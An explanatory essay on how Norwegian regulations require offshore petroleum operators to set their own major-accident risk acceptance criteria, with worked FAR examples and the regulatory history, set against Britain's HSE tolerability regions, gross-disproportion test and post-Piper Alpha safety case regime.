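# Operator-set risk acceptance criteria in Norwegian offshore safety regulation

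## What Norwegian law asks operators to decide

Offshore oil and gas production carries a small chance of very large accidents, such as a blowout, a gas explosion or the loss of a platform. Norwegian regulations require each operator, the company that runs a petroleum field on behalf of the licence holders, to set its own upper limits for major accident risk, called risk acceptance criteria. The operator must estimate the risk on its installations through risk analysis and take measures if the estimate exceeds a limit. Operators are supervised by the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), which was formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority and before that part of the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate.

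Norway is the only industrialised country that so explicitly requires operators to set their own risk acceptance criteria for offshore production, according to Vinnem (2021), in *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?* ("Should the Petroleum Safety Authority change its requirements on tolerance limits for risk?"), a report that the consultancy Preventor submitted to the regulator. A few developing countries, such as Ghana, have copied large parts of the Norwegian rules, including this requirement. In Britain, the regulator publishes the outer limit itself. Norwegian specialists disagree about whether the operators, the authorities or nobody should set these limits, and about what to call them. The regulations still use "acceptance criteria", but Vinnem prefers "tolerance criteria", arguing that most companies in the industry profess a vision of zero accidents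 and can hardly "accept" a risk at the same time.

### Section 9 of the Management Regulations

The rule takes up only a few lines. Under Section 9 of the Management Regulations, one of the sets of safety regulations that Havtil enforces, the operator must set acceptance criteria for major accident risk and for the environmental risk that comes with acute pollution. Havtil's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk* lists four things that the criteria have to cover:

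- the people on the facility as a whole, and separately any groups among them who face particular risk;
- loss of main safety functions, for offshore activities;
- acute pollution from the facility;
- damage to third parties.

The operator must then use the criteria when it assesses the results of its risk analyses. Section 9 gives no figure for any of the four and makes no provision for Havtil to approve the figures an operator picks. This omission is deliberate, as most Norwegian offshore rules are function-based, meaning they state a result and leave the means to the company. Havtil's *What characterises the regulations* lists as one benefit of such rules their emphasis on the company's own responsibility for working safely.

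A company that runs a mobile facility, such as a drilling rig, has the same duty within its own area of responsibility. Havtil explains in the guideline to Section 9 that the criteria a company chooses at the design stage largely determine whether the facility can meet them in operation. Operators with facilities in the same area should also cooperate on the principles behind their criteria, so that the results are comparable and can serve as a basis for joint emergency preparedness. The wording is "should" for this cooperation and "shall" for setting criteria.

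The guideline defines a major accident as an acute event, such as a large spill, fire or explosion, that immediately or later causes several serious injuries or deaths, serious environmental harm or major financial loss. This definition is somewhat wider than the list of criteria, because it includes financial loss while none of the four categories concerns the operator's own assets. Two agencies share responsibility for acute pollution. Havtil has authority over the risk that a spill happens, and the Norwegian Environment Agency has authority over the risk of harm to the environment. The operator's criteria must include both risks.

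Main safety functions are those that must keep working during an accident so that people can escape. *The Facilities Regulations*, from Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, require companies to define these functions clearly for each facility and name five for any platform with a permanent crew. An accident must not escalate so far that it injures people outside the immediate area. The main load-bearing structure must hold until everyone has left. The rooms used to fight the accident must stay usable until then, and the safe areas must stay intact. At least one escape route must stay open from every area where there are people until they have reached the safe areas and rescue is complete.

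Under Havtil's guideline, a criterion must also express "an upper limit for what is considered an acceptable risk level", and the operator must consider further reductions even when the analysis shows a risk below that limit. It is also "not permitted to set aside specific requirements" in the safety legislation on the basis of a risk calculation. For example, if the regulations require a fire wall, the platform still needs one even if an analysis shows that it would meet the operator's criterion without the wall.

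### How an operator expresses the risk to people

Section 9 prescribes no unit. For personnel the customary one is the fatal accident rate, or FAR, the number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. In a risk analysis the deaths are expected deaths, that is, the sum over all the accidents considered of how often each happens in a year times how many people it would kill:

FAR = (expected deaths per year ÷ hours of exposure per year) × 100,000,000

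Suppose a platform has 100 people on board at all times, which amounts to 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 hours of exposure a year. Analysts find two accidents that matter: an explosion that would kill 20 people and a fire that would kill two, which happen on average once in 1,000 years and once in 100 years respectively. Each contributes 0.02 expected deaths a year, for a total of 0.04 and a FAR of about 4.6. A worker who spends 3,000 hours a year on board would have a roughly 1 in 7,000 chance of dying in one of these accidents each year.

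The measure gives the explosion and the fire equal weight, although one of them kills ten times as many people at once. It is also an average. If ten of the 100 people on board work close to the process equipment and bear half of the expected deaths, the FAR for that group is about 23, while for the other 90 it is about 2.5. An operator that looked only at the figure for the whole platform would miss this difference, which is presumably why Section 9 requires a separate criterion for groups at particular risk. Again, the operator decides how finely to divide the crew.

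### The duty that continues below the limit

An operator must do more than meet its own criterion. Section 11 of the Framework Regulations, which sit above the Management Regulations, requires companies first to prevent or limit harm in accordance with the safety legislation, and then to reduce the risk further "to the extent possible". According to Havtil's *§ 11 Risk reduction principles*, the company must choose the technical, operational or organisational solutions that give the best results, provided that the costs are not "significantly disproportionate to the risk reduction achieved".

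Engineers call this principle ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". A company has to keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Section 11 does not use the term, but Vinnem and others treat it as Norway's ALARP requirement. The test favours safety. Suppose an additional gas detection system would cost 12 million kroner and prevent harm worth 10 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under Section 11 the company would have a hard time refusing, since a cost one fifth above the benefit is hardly a significant disproportion. If the system cost 500 million, the company could refuse with confidence. The range between those two costs is wide, and neither the section nor its guideline gives a ratio at which the disproportion becomes significant. The operator therefore has to judge this, at least in the first instance, as well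 as decide its upper limit.

Section 11 also imposes two duties that do not depend on any calculated level of risk. A company that knows too little about the effects of a solution must choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty, which Havtil describes as the precautionary principle. Companies must also replace hazardous factors with less hazardous ones where an overall assessment favours that. The Management Regulations require companies to pick the solutions and barriers with the greatest risk-reducing effect and, under Havtil's *§ 4 Risk reduction*, to prefer measures that protect everyone over measures that protect individuals. None of these provisions sets a level of risk below which the duty to consider further reduction lapses, although Havtil notes that enforcement will differ between activities with major accident potential and smaller, less risky jobs.

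Operators must meet their own acceptance criteria whatever the cost, because the guideline to Section 11 places those criteria within the "established minimum level" for health, safety and environment. Once the risk is below the limit, cost can justify not reducing it further, but only if the cost is out of all proportion to the risk reduction.

Section 11 puts the criteria in that minimum level. Its first sentence refers to the safety legislation "including internal requirements and acceptance criteria" that bear on compliance with it. On that wording, a limit that an operator sets for itself is also an obligation to the state, and an operator that exceeds its own criterion and does nothing is in breach of the regulations. This gives a cautious company a reason to avoid a strict criterion, because a lenient one is easier to meet.

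On paper, then, the criterion is the start of risk reduction. Vinnem writes that in practice the Norwegian ALARP requirement gets considerably less attention than the requirement to analyse risk and compare it with the criteria. He suggests this may be because Norwegian companies do not have to document the reduction process in the way British companies do. This is one experienced observer's judgement, and he gives no count of cases.

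### The limit that the authorities set themselves

The authorities have already set a number for one of the four categories, the loss of main safety functions. Havtil's *§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance*, in the Facilities Regulations, covers the forces and heat that an installation must withstand. Accidental loads come from misuse, technical failure or unwanted outside influences, such as a fire, an explosion or a ship collision, while environmental loads come from conditions such as waves and wind. Any accidental or environmental load with an annual likelihood of 1 in 10,000 or more must not lead to the loss of a main safety function. A load with exactly that likelihood has about a 0.3 per cent chance of occurring over thirty years of operation.

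Designers start from the frequency in the criterion and find the load that corresponds to it. Suppose an analysis finds that fires in a process area last longer than half an hour once in 2,000 years, longer than an hour once in 10,000 years, and longer than two hours once in 100,000 years. The structure that holds up the platform then has to survive the one-hour fire, but this rule does not require it to survive the two-hour fire. The regulations forbid designers to count on the cooling effect of fire water when they determine the loads, so a good sprinkler system does not justify a weaker structure.

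As worded, the 1 in 10,000 limit applies to each load separately, not to the total. A platform exposed to five independent kinds of load, each with a probability of 0.9 in 10,000 a year, could lose a main safety function about once in 2,200 years and still comply. An operator could close that gap by limiting the total in its own criterion under Section 9. It can also choose to design for heavier loads. The regulations define the "dimensioning" accidental load as the one that a system must withstand to meet the defined acceptance criteria, so a stricter criterion means a heavier design load. For main safety functions, then, operators can set stricter limits than the regulations do, but not looser ones. For the other three categories in Section 9, the regulations set no such limit, and the operator's own figure is the only risk limit of its kind.

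Around these risk limits stands a body of concrete technical rules, since, as Havtil puts it, the regulations contain prescriptive demands where it judges them necessary. The Facilities Regulations supply many examples:

- Waves with an annual likelihood above 1 in 100 must not reach areas that people occupy.
- Areas with regular traffic need at least two escape routes.
- Outer walls of the living quarters that face a process or drilling area, and that a fire there could reach, must have fire rating H-60. In a standard fire test such a wall stops flames and smoke for two hours, and for the first hour the average temperature on its far side rises by no more than 140°C.
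- Wells must be designed so that a single relief well can regain control, with exceptions in special cases.

Besides the rarer accident loads, load-bearing structures must withstand loads with an annual likelihood of 1 in 100, with the margins that engineers apply to ordinary failure. Havtil's *§ 56 Load-bearing structures and maritime systems* also requires an organisationally independent party to verify the analyses. The chance of meeting at least one hundred-year wave in thirty years is about 26 per cent.

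The technical rules make one exception, for simple facilities without accommodation that people visit only for maintenance, in daylight and decent weather. For these, a company may choose simpler solutions than the prescribed ones if special assessments prove them satisfactory, but the design must meet the requirements for acceptable risk in Section 9. The operator's own criterion therefore matters more on a small unmanned platform than on a large one with a crew.

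A company planning a large platform works through these layers in roughly the following order. It builds in the prescribed features whatever its analysis shows. It checks that no load with an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 or more would disable a main safety function. It compares the calculated risk to people, the sea and third parties with its own limits, and changes the design at any cost if the risk is too high. Then it considers the remaining possible measures and adopts each one whose cost is not significantly disproportionate to the risk reduction. The operator's own limits affect the design most when they are tight. If they are so loose that any platform built to the technical rules would meet them, the comparison changes nothing, and any further risk reduction depends on the last step. The evidence on whether Norwegian operators' limits have been tight is contested.

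### How the rules came about

Upper limits on deaths existed in Norway before there was any duty to set them. Vinnem's history starts with *Risikoanalyse*, a booklet that Jenssen and Sande published in 1973. It described the principles of risk analysis and gave the highest death frequencies that a system should have. Jenssen and Sande called these limits functional requirements for safety analysis, but they were in effect acceptance criteria.

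The regulator took up the idea after the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating platform used as living quarters in the North Sea, capsized in March 1980 and 123 people died. A research project in the safety department of the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate then produced a set of principles for evaluating the safety of platform concepts, published in 1981. The document introduced risk analysis into the development of new offshore platforms for the first time, along with a criterion of 1 in 10,000 a year. Designers could disregard given types of accident if they were rarer than that. The load criterion in today's Facilities Regulations uses the same number in much the same way. Vinnem explicitly credits the document to the Directorate because Proactima, a consultancy that reviewed the use of acceptance criteria for the regulator in 2020, had linked it to DNV, a classification society.

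The authorities set their own number before they required operators to set theirs. That requirement dates from 1991, when the Directorate issued fourteen function-based regulations. One of them, the risk analysis regulations, required the operator of a field to establish safety objectives and acceptance criteria for risk. In 2001 the Directorate merged the fourteen into four. Vinnem finds that the demand for acceptance criteria has in practice stayed the same since 1991, apart from a growing interest in environmental risk. In 2003 the Petroleum Safety Authority split off from the Directorate and also took over onshore petroleum plants, which is why Section 9 now covers both offshore and onshore facilities.

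The meaning of risk did change. Risk analysts had commonly treated it in terms of probabilities and consequences, as a FAR does. Since 2015 the regulations have reflected a broader notion, and the guideline to Section 11 of the Framework Regulations now reads: "Risk means the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty." Consequences here include deaths and spills as well as the conditions and incidents that could lead to them. The uncertainty concerns which incidents can occur, how often, and what harm they would do.

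Two platforms can have the same calculated FAR even if one is a familiar type with decades of operating data and the other is built around untried equipment. Their risk is equal on the older view but not on the newer one, because much less is known about what could go wrong on the second platform. A single upper limit does not reflect this difference, since both platforms fall on the same side of it. Operators have to account for it through the quality of the analysis and by following the instruction in Section 11 to choose solutions that reduce uncertainty where knowledge is lacking. The regulator wrote more about uncertainty and the state of knowledge in a 2018 memorandum on risk management, but operators still had to compare their results with acceptance criteria.

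As of January 2026, Section 9 had last been changed on 1 January 2018. That change probably extended the duty to companies that run mobile facilities, since an undated consultation paper, Havtil's *Endringsforskrift til styringsforskriften med veiledning*, proposes the first sentence in exactly its present form. The stated reason was to bring the requirement into line with what rig owners already did, and the regulator expected no economic consequences. Havtil's *Endringsforskrifter til høring 2024* (2024) proposed rewording the guideline's reference to NORSOK Z-013, the Norwegian industry's standard for risk analysis. The guideline in Havtil's *Guidelines regarding the management regulations*, updated in December 2024, points to that standard for a complementary description of the criteria for main safety functions. The upper limit and the ban on setting aside specific requirements do not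 depend on that reference.

The last two annual rounds of amendments give no sign of a larger reform. The regulator's covering letter for the 2025 round, Havtil's *Høring av endringer i HMS-regelverket for petroleumsvirksomheten* (2025), focuses on discharges and chemicals and does not mention acceptance criteria. The 2026 proposals, in Havtil's *Endringsforskrifter til høring 2026* (2026), would amend several parts of the Management Regulations but not Section 9 or its guideline. The most closely related change is to Section 17, which covers the risk analyses whose results operators compare with their criteria. Those analyses would also have to identify the digital security measures that a facility needs to stay technically sound. The deadline for comments was 1 October 2026, according to Havtil's *Revidert høring av endringer i HMS-regelverket for petroleumsvirksomheten* (2026).

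## The case for letting operators set the limit

Since 1991, Norway's authorities have let operators set most risk limits. The main argument for doing so is internal control, the principle that the company running an activity is responsible for finding and controlling its hazards, while the regulator supervises how it does so. The company must have a documented management system that keeps it within the rules and lets it show that it complies. Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020) call internal control a cornerstone of Norwegian petroleum regulation in *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* ("Use of risk acceptance criteria"), the review that Proactima carried out for the regulator. They set out the arguments in favour, although they see serious problems with acceptance criteria.

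### Why the state requires a limit but leaves the figure to the company

Until 1980, several Norwegian authorities each wrote rules for their own part of the offshore industry without coordinating them. The rules were detailed, hard to follow and in places contradictory, and enforcing them took a great deal of inspection. According to Abrahamsen and colleagues, responsibility for safety came to be seen as having partly passed to the authorities. People died in accidents on the Norwegian shelf every year from 1974 to 1978, and the *Alexander L. Kielland* capsized in 1980. These accidents discredited the old system, although they do not prove that detailed rules were to blame, since the industry was also new.

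A reform in 1985 made the licence holders responsible for safety, gave the operator full responsibility for daily operation, and laid the basis for today's function-based rules. The duty to set acceptance criteria followed six years later and was consistent with this division of responsibility. The authorities could require a company to decide how much risk was too much, but if they had decided this themselves, they would have taken back part of the responsibility they had given the company. If a platform explodes after meeting a limit set by the state, the operator can reply that it did what the state asked, whereas an operator that chose its own limit has to defend both the limit and the platform.

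This division is not absolute, because the authorities set the 1 in 10,000 criterion for main safety functions. Operators have worked with that figure for four decades in a system that holds them responsible, so a limit set by the state need not undermine internal control. When Abrahamsen and colleagues discuss Vinnem's question of why the authorities do not tighten the limits on risk to people, their first answer is that the system is based on operators specifying those limits, which describes the division without justifying it.

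A better defence is that the operator knows its own installation. Until someone has analysed an installation, it is hard to tell what a given limit will require, and a limit set without that knowledge may rule out a design that is good overall. An authority that set one limit for the whole shelf would face this problem on every platform. If the limit were loose enough for an old, crowded platform to meet, it might require nothing of a new one, and tightening it to challenge the new platform might force the old one to close. Abrahamsen and colleagues expect that the authorities would settle for a relatively weak limit because they couldn't foresee the consequences of an ambitious one. The state might therefore choose no better than operators, though it doesn't follow that operators choose well.

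Another worry is that an official limit would become a target. The authorities would signal which risks matter by putting numbers on them, and the industry might concentrate on those at the expense of others. But the same review finds that any numerical criterion, including an operator's own, tends to narrow the analysis to meeting it. The argument therefore supports operator-set limits only if operators treat their figure as a reference point and keep looking at the risks it leaves out. Section 11 of the Framework Regulations makes that harder because it turns the operator's figure into a binding minimum.

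### What a stated limit does for workers, companies and authorities

Whether to have a limit is a separate question from who should set it. Abrahamsen and colleagues sort the arguments for having one by whose interests they serve.

The limit is meant to secure a minimum level of protection for workers, the environment and the installation. A company designing a platform weighs safety against cost, schedule and production, and the limit restricts how far it can trade safety away. A typical criterion is a FAR of 10. The platform in the earlier example, with a FAR of about 4.6, would pass. If the operator applied the same limit to the ten people who work near the process equipment as a group, their FAR of about 23 would exceed it, and the operator would have to change the design whatever the cost.

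A limit simplifies the company's decisions. Large projects involve many contractors, and with numerical requirements each one knows what its part has to achieve. The contractors can then work separately, and anyone can quickly check whether a result falls short. An explicit limit and a documented result also show why the company accepted a design, and applying the same limit to every decision of the same kind makes its decisions consistent. The limit can still differ between, say, an office on land and a process area offshore, provided that the two don't conflict.

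The authorities want assurance that companies meet society's expectations, including Parliament's goal that the industry should lead the world in health, safety and environment. A limit also gives inspectors something to check, but Abrahamsen and colleagues call that check fairly meaningless unless the inspectors also look at how the company justified its limit and what the risk analysis assumed.

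One general reason for having a limit is that it forces decision-makers to consider risk when other interests are pressing. The reviewers doubt that Norwegian operators need this reminder, because risk is already central to the rules and to the industry's thinking, but they have seen it help in platform design. The organisation that designs a platform finishes its job when the design is complete, and it can be under pressure to make choices that suit the project but not the decades of operation afterwards. Safety engineers in such projects argue for a robust design early, so that the explosion analysis does not later come out above 1 in 10,000. The limit therefore influences the design before anyone has calculated the risk. However, the authorities set this limit, so the example supports having limits more than it supports letting operators choose them.

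Some in the industry make a similar argument about construction yards. After several deaths at yards abroad, they said that a contractor without acceptance criteria loses an incentive to follow up safety as clearly as it should. This is an opinion, and the review does not compare yards with and without criteria.

Most of these reasons would apply equally if the state set the limit. Consistency might even improve, because operator-set limits are consistent only within each company. The case for letting operators set it therefore depends on internal control, their knowledge of the installation, and whether something stops them from choosing a limit that favors their own interests too much.

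### What is supposed to keep the choice honest

An operator bears only part of the harm from an accident, which gives it a reason to choose a lenient limit. Defenders of the Norwegian system reply that the operator doesn't choose alone, because the authority that supervises it and the unions and companies it works with can all object.

Havtil supervises the management system that produces the figure and can issue guidance or impose sanctions, but it does not approve the figure itself. According to Abrahamsen and colleagues, this arrangement depends on the regulator trusting that companies have the right systems, and on the unions trusting that the regulator checks them properly. The authorities remain answerable to society for what counts as safe enough, even when a company has set the figure.

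The weak point of the present system is that the regulations do not require operators to justify their criteria, so an inspector who finds a limit too lenient has little basis for challenging it. The reviewers recommend that the authorities consider such a requirement if Norway keeps the system. A company would have to justify which risks its criteria cover, what form they take and what level they set. It would also have to show that the criteria are consistent with each other, for instance that a FAR limit of 10 agrees with the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequence, that it uses for everyday decisions. Supporters of operator-set limits have good reason to back this change, because it would give the regulator grounds to challenge a figure without having to set one. The reviewers consider an improved version of today's system the most interesting option in practice and the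 least risky, but they do not recommend it over the alternatives.

Unions, employers and authorities also develop the regulations together, which is known in Norway as three-party cooperation. Abrahamsen and colleagues argue that the regulations need not spell everything out because the parties can work out solutions among themselves. The law allows for this by using legal standards, which are terms whose meaning depends on established practice or widespread attitudes outside the law and therefore changes over time. Workers' representatives can thus influence what the industry regards as sound practice. Their influence on any particular limit is less direct, because Section 9 of the Management Regulations requires the operator alone to set it.

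Other oil companies provide a further check. Operators in the same area should coordinate the principles behind their criteria, as Havtil's guideline to Section 9 has it. Within a single field, several companies usually share the licence, and those that are not the operator have a legal duty to see to it that the operator does its job. The industry association's advice on this duty is in Offshore Norge's *Recommended guidelines for managing major accident risk in licences* (2015). Partners should make their own assessments of what the operator is doing and planning. To make that possible, the operator should:

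- give them insight, on request, into its risk analyses and into the maintenance status of critical equipment;
- invite them to audits that deal with major accident risk, and tell them what the regulator's audits found;
- share its assessment of major accident risk before the main decisions, such as the choice of concept for a new development;
- hold working meetings on the subject before exploration drilling, regularly during operation, and before removing an installation.

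The guidelines are recommendations, and "insight" may mean reading documents on the operator's premises without receiving a copy. They do not mention acceptance criteria, and their list of typical participants in the working meetings does not include union representatives or the regulator. Partners do have a strong reason to look closely, because they would share the loss from an accident, but they would also share the cost of a stricter limit. The arrangement is a convincing check on carelessness, but a much less convincing one on a limit that is too lenient for society and convenient for every company in the licence.

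### What the industry itself has proposed

In 2015 the oil companies' own association, then called Norsk olje og gass and now Offshore Norge, proposed to stop checking most designs against numerical limits, even though the companies set those limits themselves. The association had asked a working group, mostly from operating companies, to review how the industry used risk analysis. *Use of risk acceptance criteria in Norwegian offshore industry* (Hokstad, Vatn and colleagues, 2004) had pointed out a decade earlier that analysts tied these analyses closely to acceptance criteria.

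*Formålstjenlige risikoanalyser* ("Fit-for-purpose risk analyses"), a 2015 memo from Norsk olje og gass, describes how risk models had become so detailed that they needed information the designers did not yet have when they made the important choices. The results often arrived after the project had moved on, when they could only confirm what the designers had already decided. Analysts also started nearly from scratch on each platform, although the industry had 20 to 30 years of experience to draw on.

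The group wanted to abandon traditional quantitative analyses that calculate probabilities in detail and check them against preset criteria, naming FAR and the 1 in 10,000 limit as examples. Designers would instead use "worst credible events". For a fire in the process plant, this means the worst fire that one section of the plant could feed, assuming that the emergency shutdown and pressure relief systems work. The platform would have to withstand that fire, but designers would not need to calculate how often it would happen. They would start from how much fuel the section holds and how fast it burns, rather than from the frequencies of fires of different lengths used in the earlier example. A broader qualitative assessment would deal with anything worse. Explosions are harder to treat this way, because a platform often cannot withstand every explosion that is physically possible in an area.

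Operators and contractors developed the idea between 2018 and 2020 in a project called RISP, short for "Risk informed decision support in development projects". It covers the design of installations, not their operation. Abrahamsen and colleagues describe its main device, the "validity envelope", as a set of conditions that designers use to judge whether an area is ordinary enough for simplified models. If it is, they can build a recognised solution without a full risk analysis. Less conventional designs require more analysis. RISP also adds an extended hazard review that looks for special features early on, so that designers don't mistake an unusual area for a standard one.

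The method is appealing for a platform that closely resembles its predecessors, but its proof of safety is indirect. A recognised solution counts as safe enough because earlier analyses compared it with the acceptance criteria, so any flaws in those criteria carry over to RISP. If the criteria were lenient, meeting them is weak evidence of safety. Vinnem has criticised the project, and the favourable assessments of it are not fully independent. Terje Aven and Willy Røed took part in the 2015 working group and co-wrote the 2020 review, and some members of the review team had central roles in RISP.

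The memo called for a discussion of changes to the rules on acceptance criteria and main safety functions, and it listed changed regulations as a long-term goal. So the industry has defended the company's responsibility for managing risk and its freedom to choose the method far more than it has defended numerical limits. On limits, it is closer to those who would drop fixed limits than to those who want operators to keep setting them.

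### Two commitments

Letting operators set the limit can keep people safe only if operators do two things that the limit does not require. The first is to revise their limits as practice improves. Suppose an operator's limit is a FAR of 10 and better designs bring its platforms down to 5. If the limit stays at 10, the next platform can be twice as dangerous as the last and still comply. Abrahamsen and colleagues write that whether criteria improve safety depends on whether they become more ambitious over time. A defender can answer that safety improves through technology and the technical standards that the industry updates. The reviewers accept that the duty to improve need not mean changing the criteria, but in that case the improvement does not come from the limit.

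The second is to meet the duty to reduce risk below the limit. To do this, the operator has to look for measures, since nobody can weigh the cost of a measure that nobody has suggested. A regulator can judge a company's reasons for rejecting a gas detector, but it is much harder for it to tell whether the company has thought of enough measures, or of the right ones.

The reviewers doubt that operators keep either commitment. The position could still hold if they kept only one, because either tightening their limits or meeting the further duty would reduce risk. But if operators met the duty and never changed their limits, it would be hard to say why they needed limits of their own. If they do neither, workers depend on the prescribed technical rules and the authorities' 1 in 10,000 limit, and the operator's own limit protects them only against unusually poor designs.

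## The British approach: a limit published by the regulator and a duty to go lower

British law required employers to reduce risk long before any regulator set a numerical limit on it. The limit therefore matters less in Britain than it is meant to in Norway. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, publishes the limit as guidance, and an offshore operator whose risk is below it must still justify every decision not to reduce that risk further.

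### Gross disproportion

The duty is to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of this phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A miner had died when the unsupported side of an underground roadway collapsed, and to escape liability the Coal Board had to show that preventing the fall had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk, before any accident happens, against the sacrifice needed to avert it in money, time and trouble. The owner may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board lost because it had not shown such a disproportion.

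Under this ruling, an owner cannot justify omitting a precaution because it costs slightly more than its benefit. An owner who never compared the two has no excuse either, because they have no comparison to present in court. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied the duty to employers generally. When a company is prosecuted for failing to do everything reasonably practicable, the Act requires the company to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

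HSE turned this into a working rule for offshore operators in 2006. Under HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, an operator should adopt any practicable measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Norway's test of "significantly disproportionate" cost is worded similarly, but the British test has a ratio. HSE values preventing one death at £1 million, a 2001 figure. Offshore companies typically multiply this by six to set the threshold for gross disproportion, and HSE considers six the minimum for offshore use. The high factor allows for uncertainty in the estimates and for society's particular aversion to accidents that kill many people.

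Suppose better fire protection for a platform would cost £4 million and prevent 0.04 expected deaths a year for 25 years, or one death in total. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis that values preventing a death at £1 million would reject it, but the British rule requires the operator to install it because the cost is below £6 million per death prevented.

### Three regions of risk

The gross disproportion test sets no ceiling on risk, so a company could carry on with a very dangerous job without any precautions if all of them were ruinously expensive. The published limits go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE recounts that he thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public had too little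 information to understand how the state regulated nuclear safety.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published risk limits first for nuclear power and later for hazards in general. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), its general guidance, divides risk into three regions, with boundaries expressed as one person's yearly risk of death.

| Region | Worker | Member of the public | What follows |
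|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the controls working; HSE would not usually ask for more, but the legal duty remains |

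The upper limit for workers is high. Someone exposed to the limit of 1 in 1,000 per year for forty years would have about a 4 per cent chance of dying from work. HSE describes this limit as just tolerable for any substantial group of workers over a large part of their working lives. The limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider ..." is ten times stricter.

HSE uses "tolerable", as distinct from "acceptable", for risks that people put up with in return for a benefit, such as a job or an electricity supply, on the understanding that somebody has assessed the risk properly and keeps reducing it. HSE expects its procedures to push risks down towards the bottom of the tolerable region or below it. A company that stops just under the upper limit without looking for further measures breaches its duty.

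HSE built the framework from three simpler rules, each of which it found inadequate on its own. A rule based on equity sets a maximum risk so that everyone has the same minimum protection, but it can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at great cost. A rule based on utility compares costs with benefits and allows any level of risk if reducing it costs enough. A rule based on technology requires the most advanced controls everywhere, so furniture makers would need the same clean rooms as medicine manufacturers. In the framework, the equity rule governs the top region and the utility rule mostly governs the other two. The technology rule supplements them in all three regions, mainly through good practice.

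HSE expects companies to follow good practice "irrespective of specific risk estimates", which means adopting at least the precautions in legislation, approved codes and recognised standards, or something equally protective. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the machine must have one even if it runs for only ten minutes a week. Norway also bans companies from using a risk calculation to set aside specific requirements. In both countries, much of the protection comes from rules that apply whatever the estimated risk.

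HSE also warns that its figures are guidelines for use with common sense, and that public concern can outweigh them. Between 1994 and 1999, the average yearly risk of dying from a gas fire, explosion or poisoning in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is in the broadly acceptable region. HSE still enforced firmly, because some landlords were saving money on simple safety checks and endangering their tenants. The risk to a small group was much higher than the average, and people objected to the reason for it.

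HSE proposes a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on a political decision about one place, the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautions that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

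Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, a group of risk consultants, argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry has not always kept to these cautions, and they note how widely companies use the 2001 document. HSE has since moved the document to the National Archives and is republishing the framework on its website. In June 2025 it said it did not intend to change the principles.

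### Piper Alpha and the safety case

The three regions apply to every industry. Offshore, HSE also judges an operator's whole safety argument before production starts, a requirement that resulted from the disaster on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British sector of the North Sea. In July 1988 leaking gas exploded on the platform. The fires ruptured high-pressure pipelines and destroyed most of the platform, killing 165 people on board and two rescuers.

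Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 with 106 recommendations. The central one was that the operator or owner of every installation should prepare a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance, as HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006) records. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the installation is safe enough. The recommendation left the regulator to decide whether to accept that argument, but set no risk figure for either the operator's case or the regulator's decision.

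For most of the British shelf the current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The operator of a new production platform sends its safety case to the authorities at least six months before operation begins, and may not start until they have accepted it. The case must demonstrate that:

- the management system is adequate to ensure compliance with safety law, including by contractors;
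- the operator has arranged independent audits of that system;
- the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- it has evaluated the risks and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them.

The operator must review the whole case at least every five years and send the authorities a summary of the results. HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator share the work of accepting cases and carrying out inspections, in a partnership called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator.

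The regulations do not include the 1 in 1,000 limit in their list of what a safety case must demonstrate. A 2005 revision replaced the explicit requirement to demonstrate that risks are ALARP with a requirement to demonstrate compliance with the law. HSE insists that this is no lower standard, because the law itself requires companies to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The same revision dropped the specific requirement for quantified risk analysis, so operators can now use qualitative methods for some risks if they explain the choice.

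Under HSE's assessment principles, the operator should systematically identify a range of possible safety measures, analyse the safety benefit of each, evaluate whether it is reasonably practicable, and explain how it will carry out those that are. This creates a written record of the rejected measures as well as the adopted ones, so an inspector can ask why a particular measure is missing or why the operator considered only five.

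HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance for inspectors on the previous regulations, describes acceptance of a safety case as a matter of professional judgement that "does not mean that the installation is safe". To "demonstrate" means to show rather than to prove, and inspectors do not verify the operator's information when they accept a case. Verification is done separately by independent specialists whom the operator engages and through later inspections. However, HSE can reject the case for a platform that is well within the 1 in 1,000 limit, because under the same guidance a demonstration is deficient if further risk reduction measures are reasonably practicable.

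Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE assessed and accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by the end of November 1995 and refused none. HSE accepted many of them only after operators had committed in the safety case to major improvement programmes, sometimes following long discussions. Operators seem to have made these commitments because HSE could otherwise have refused their cases.

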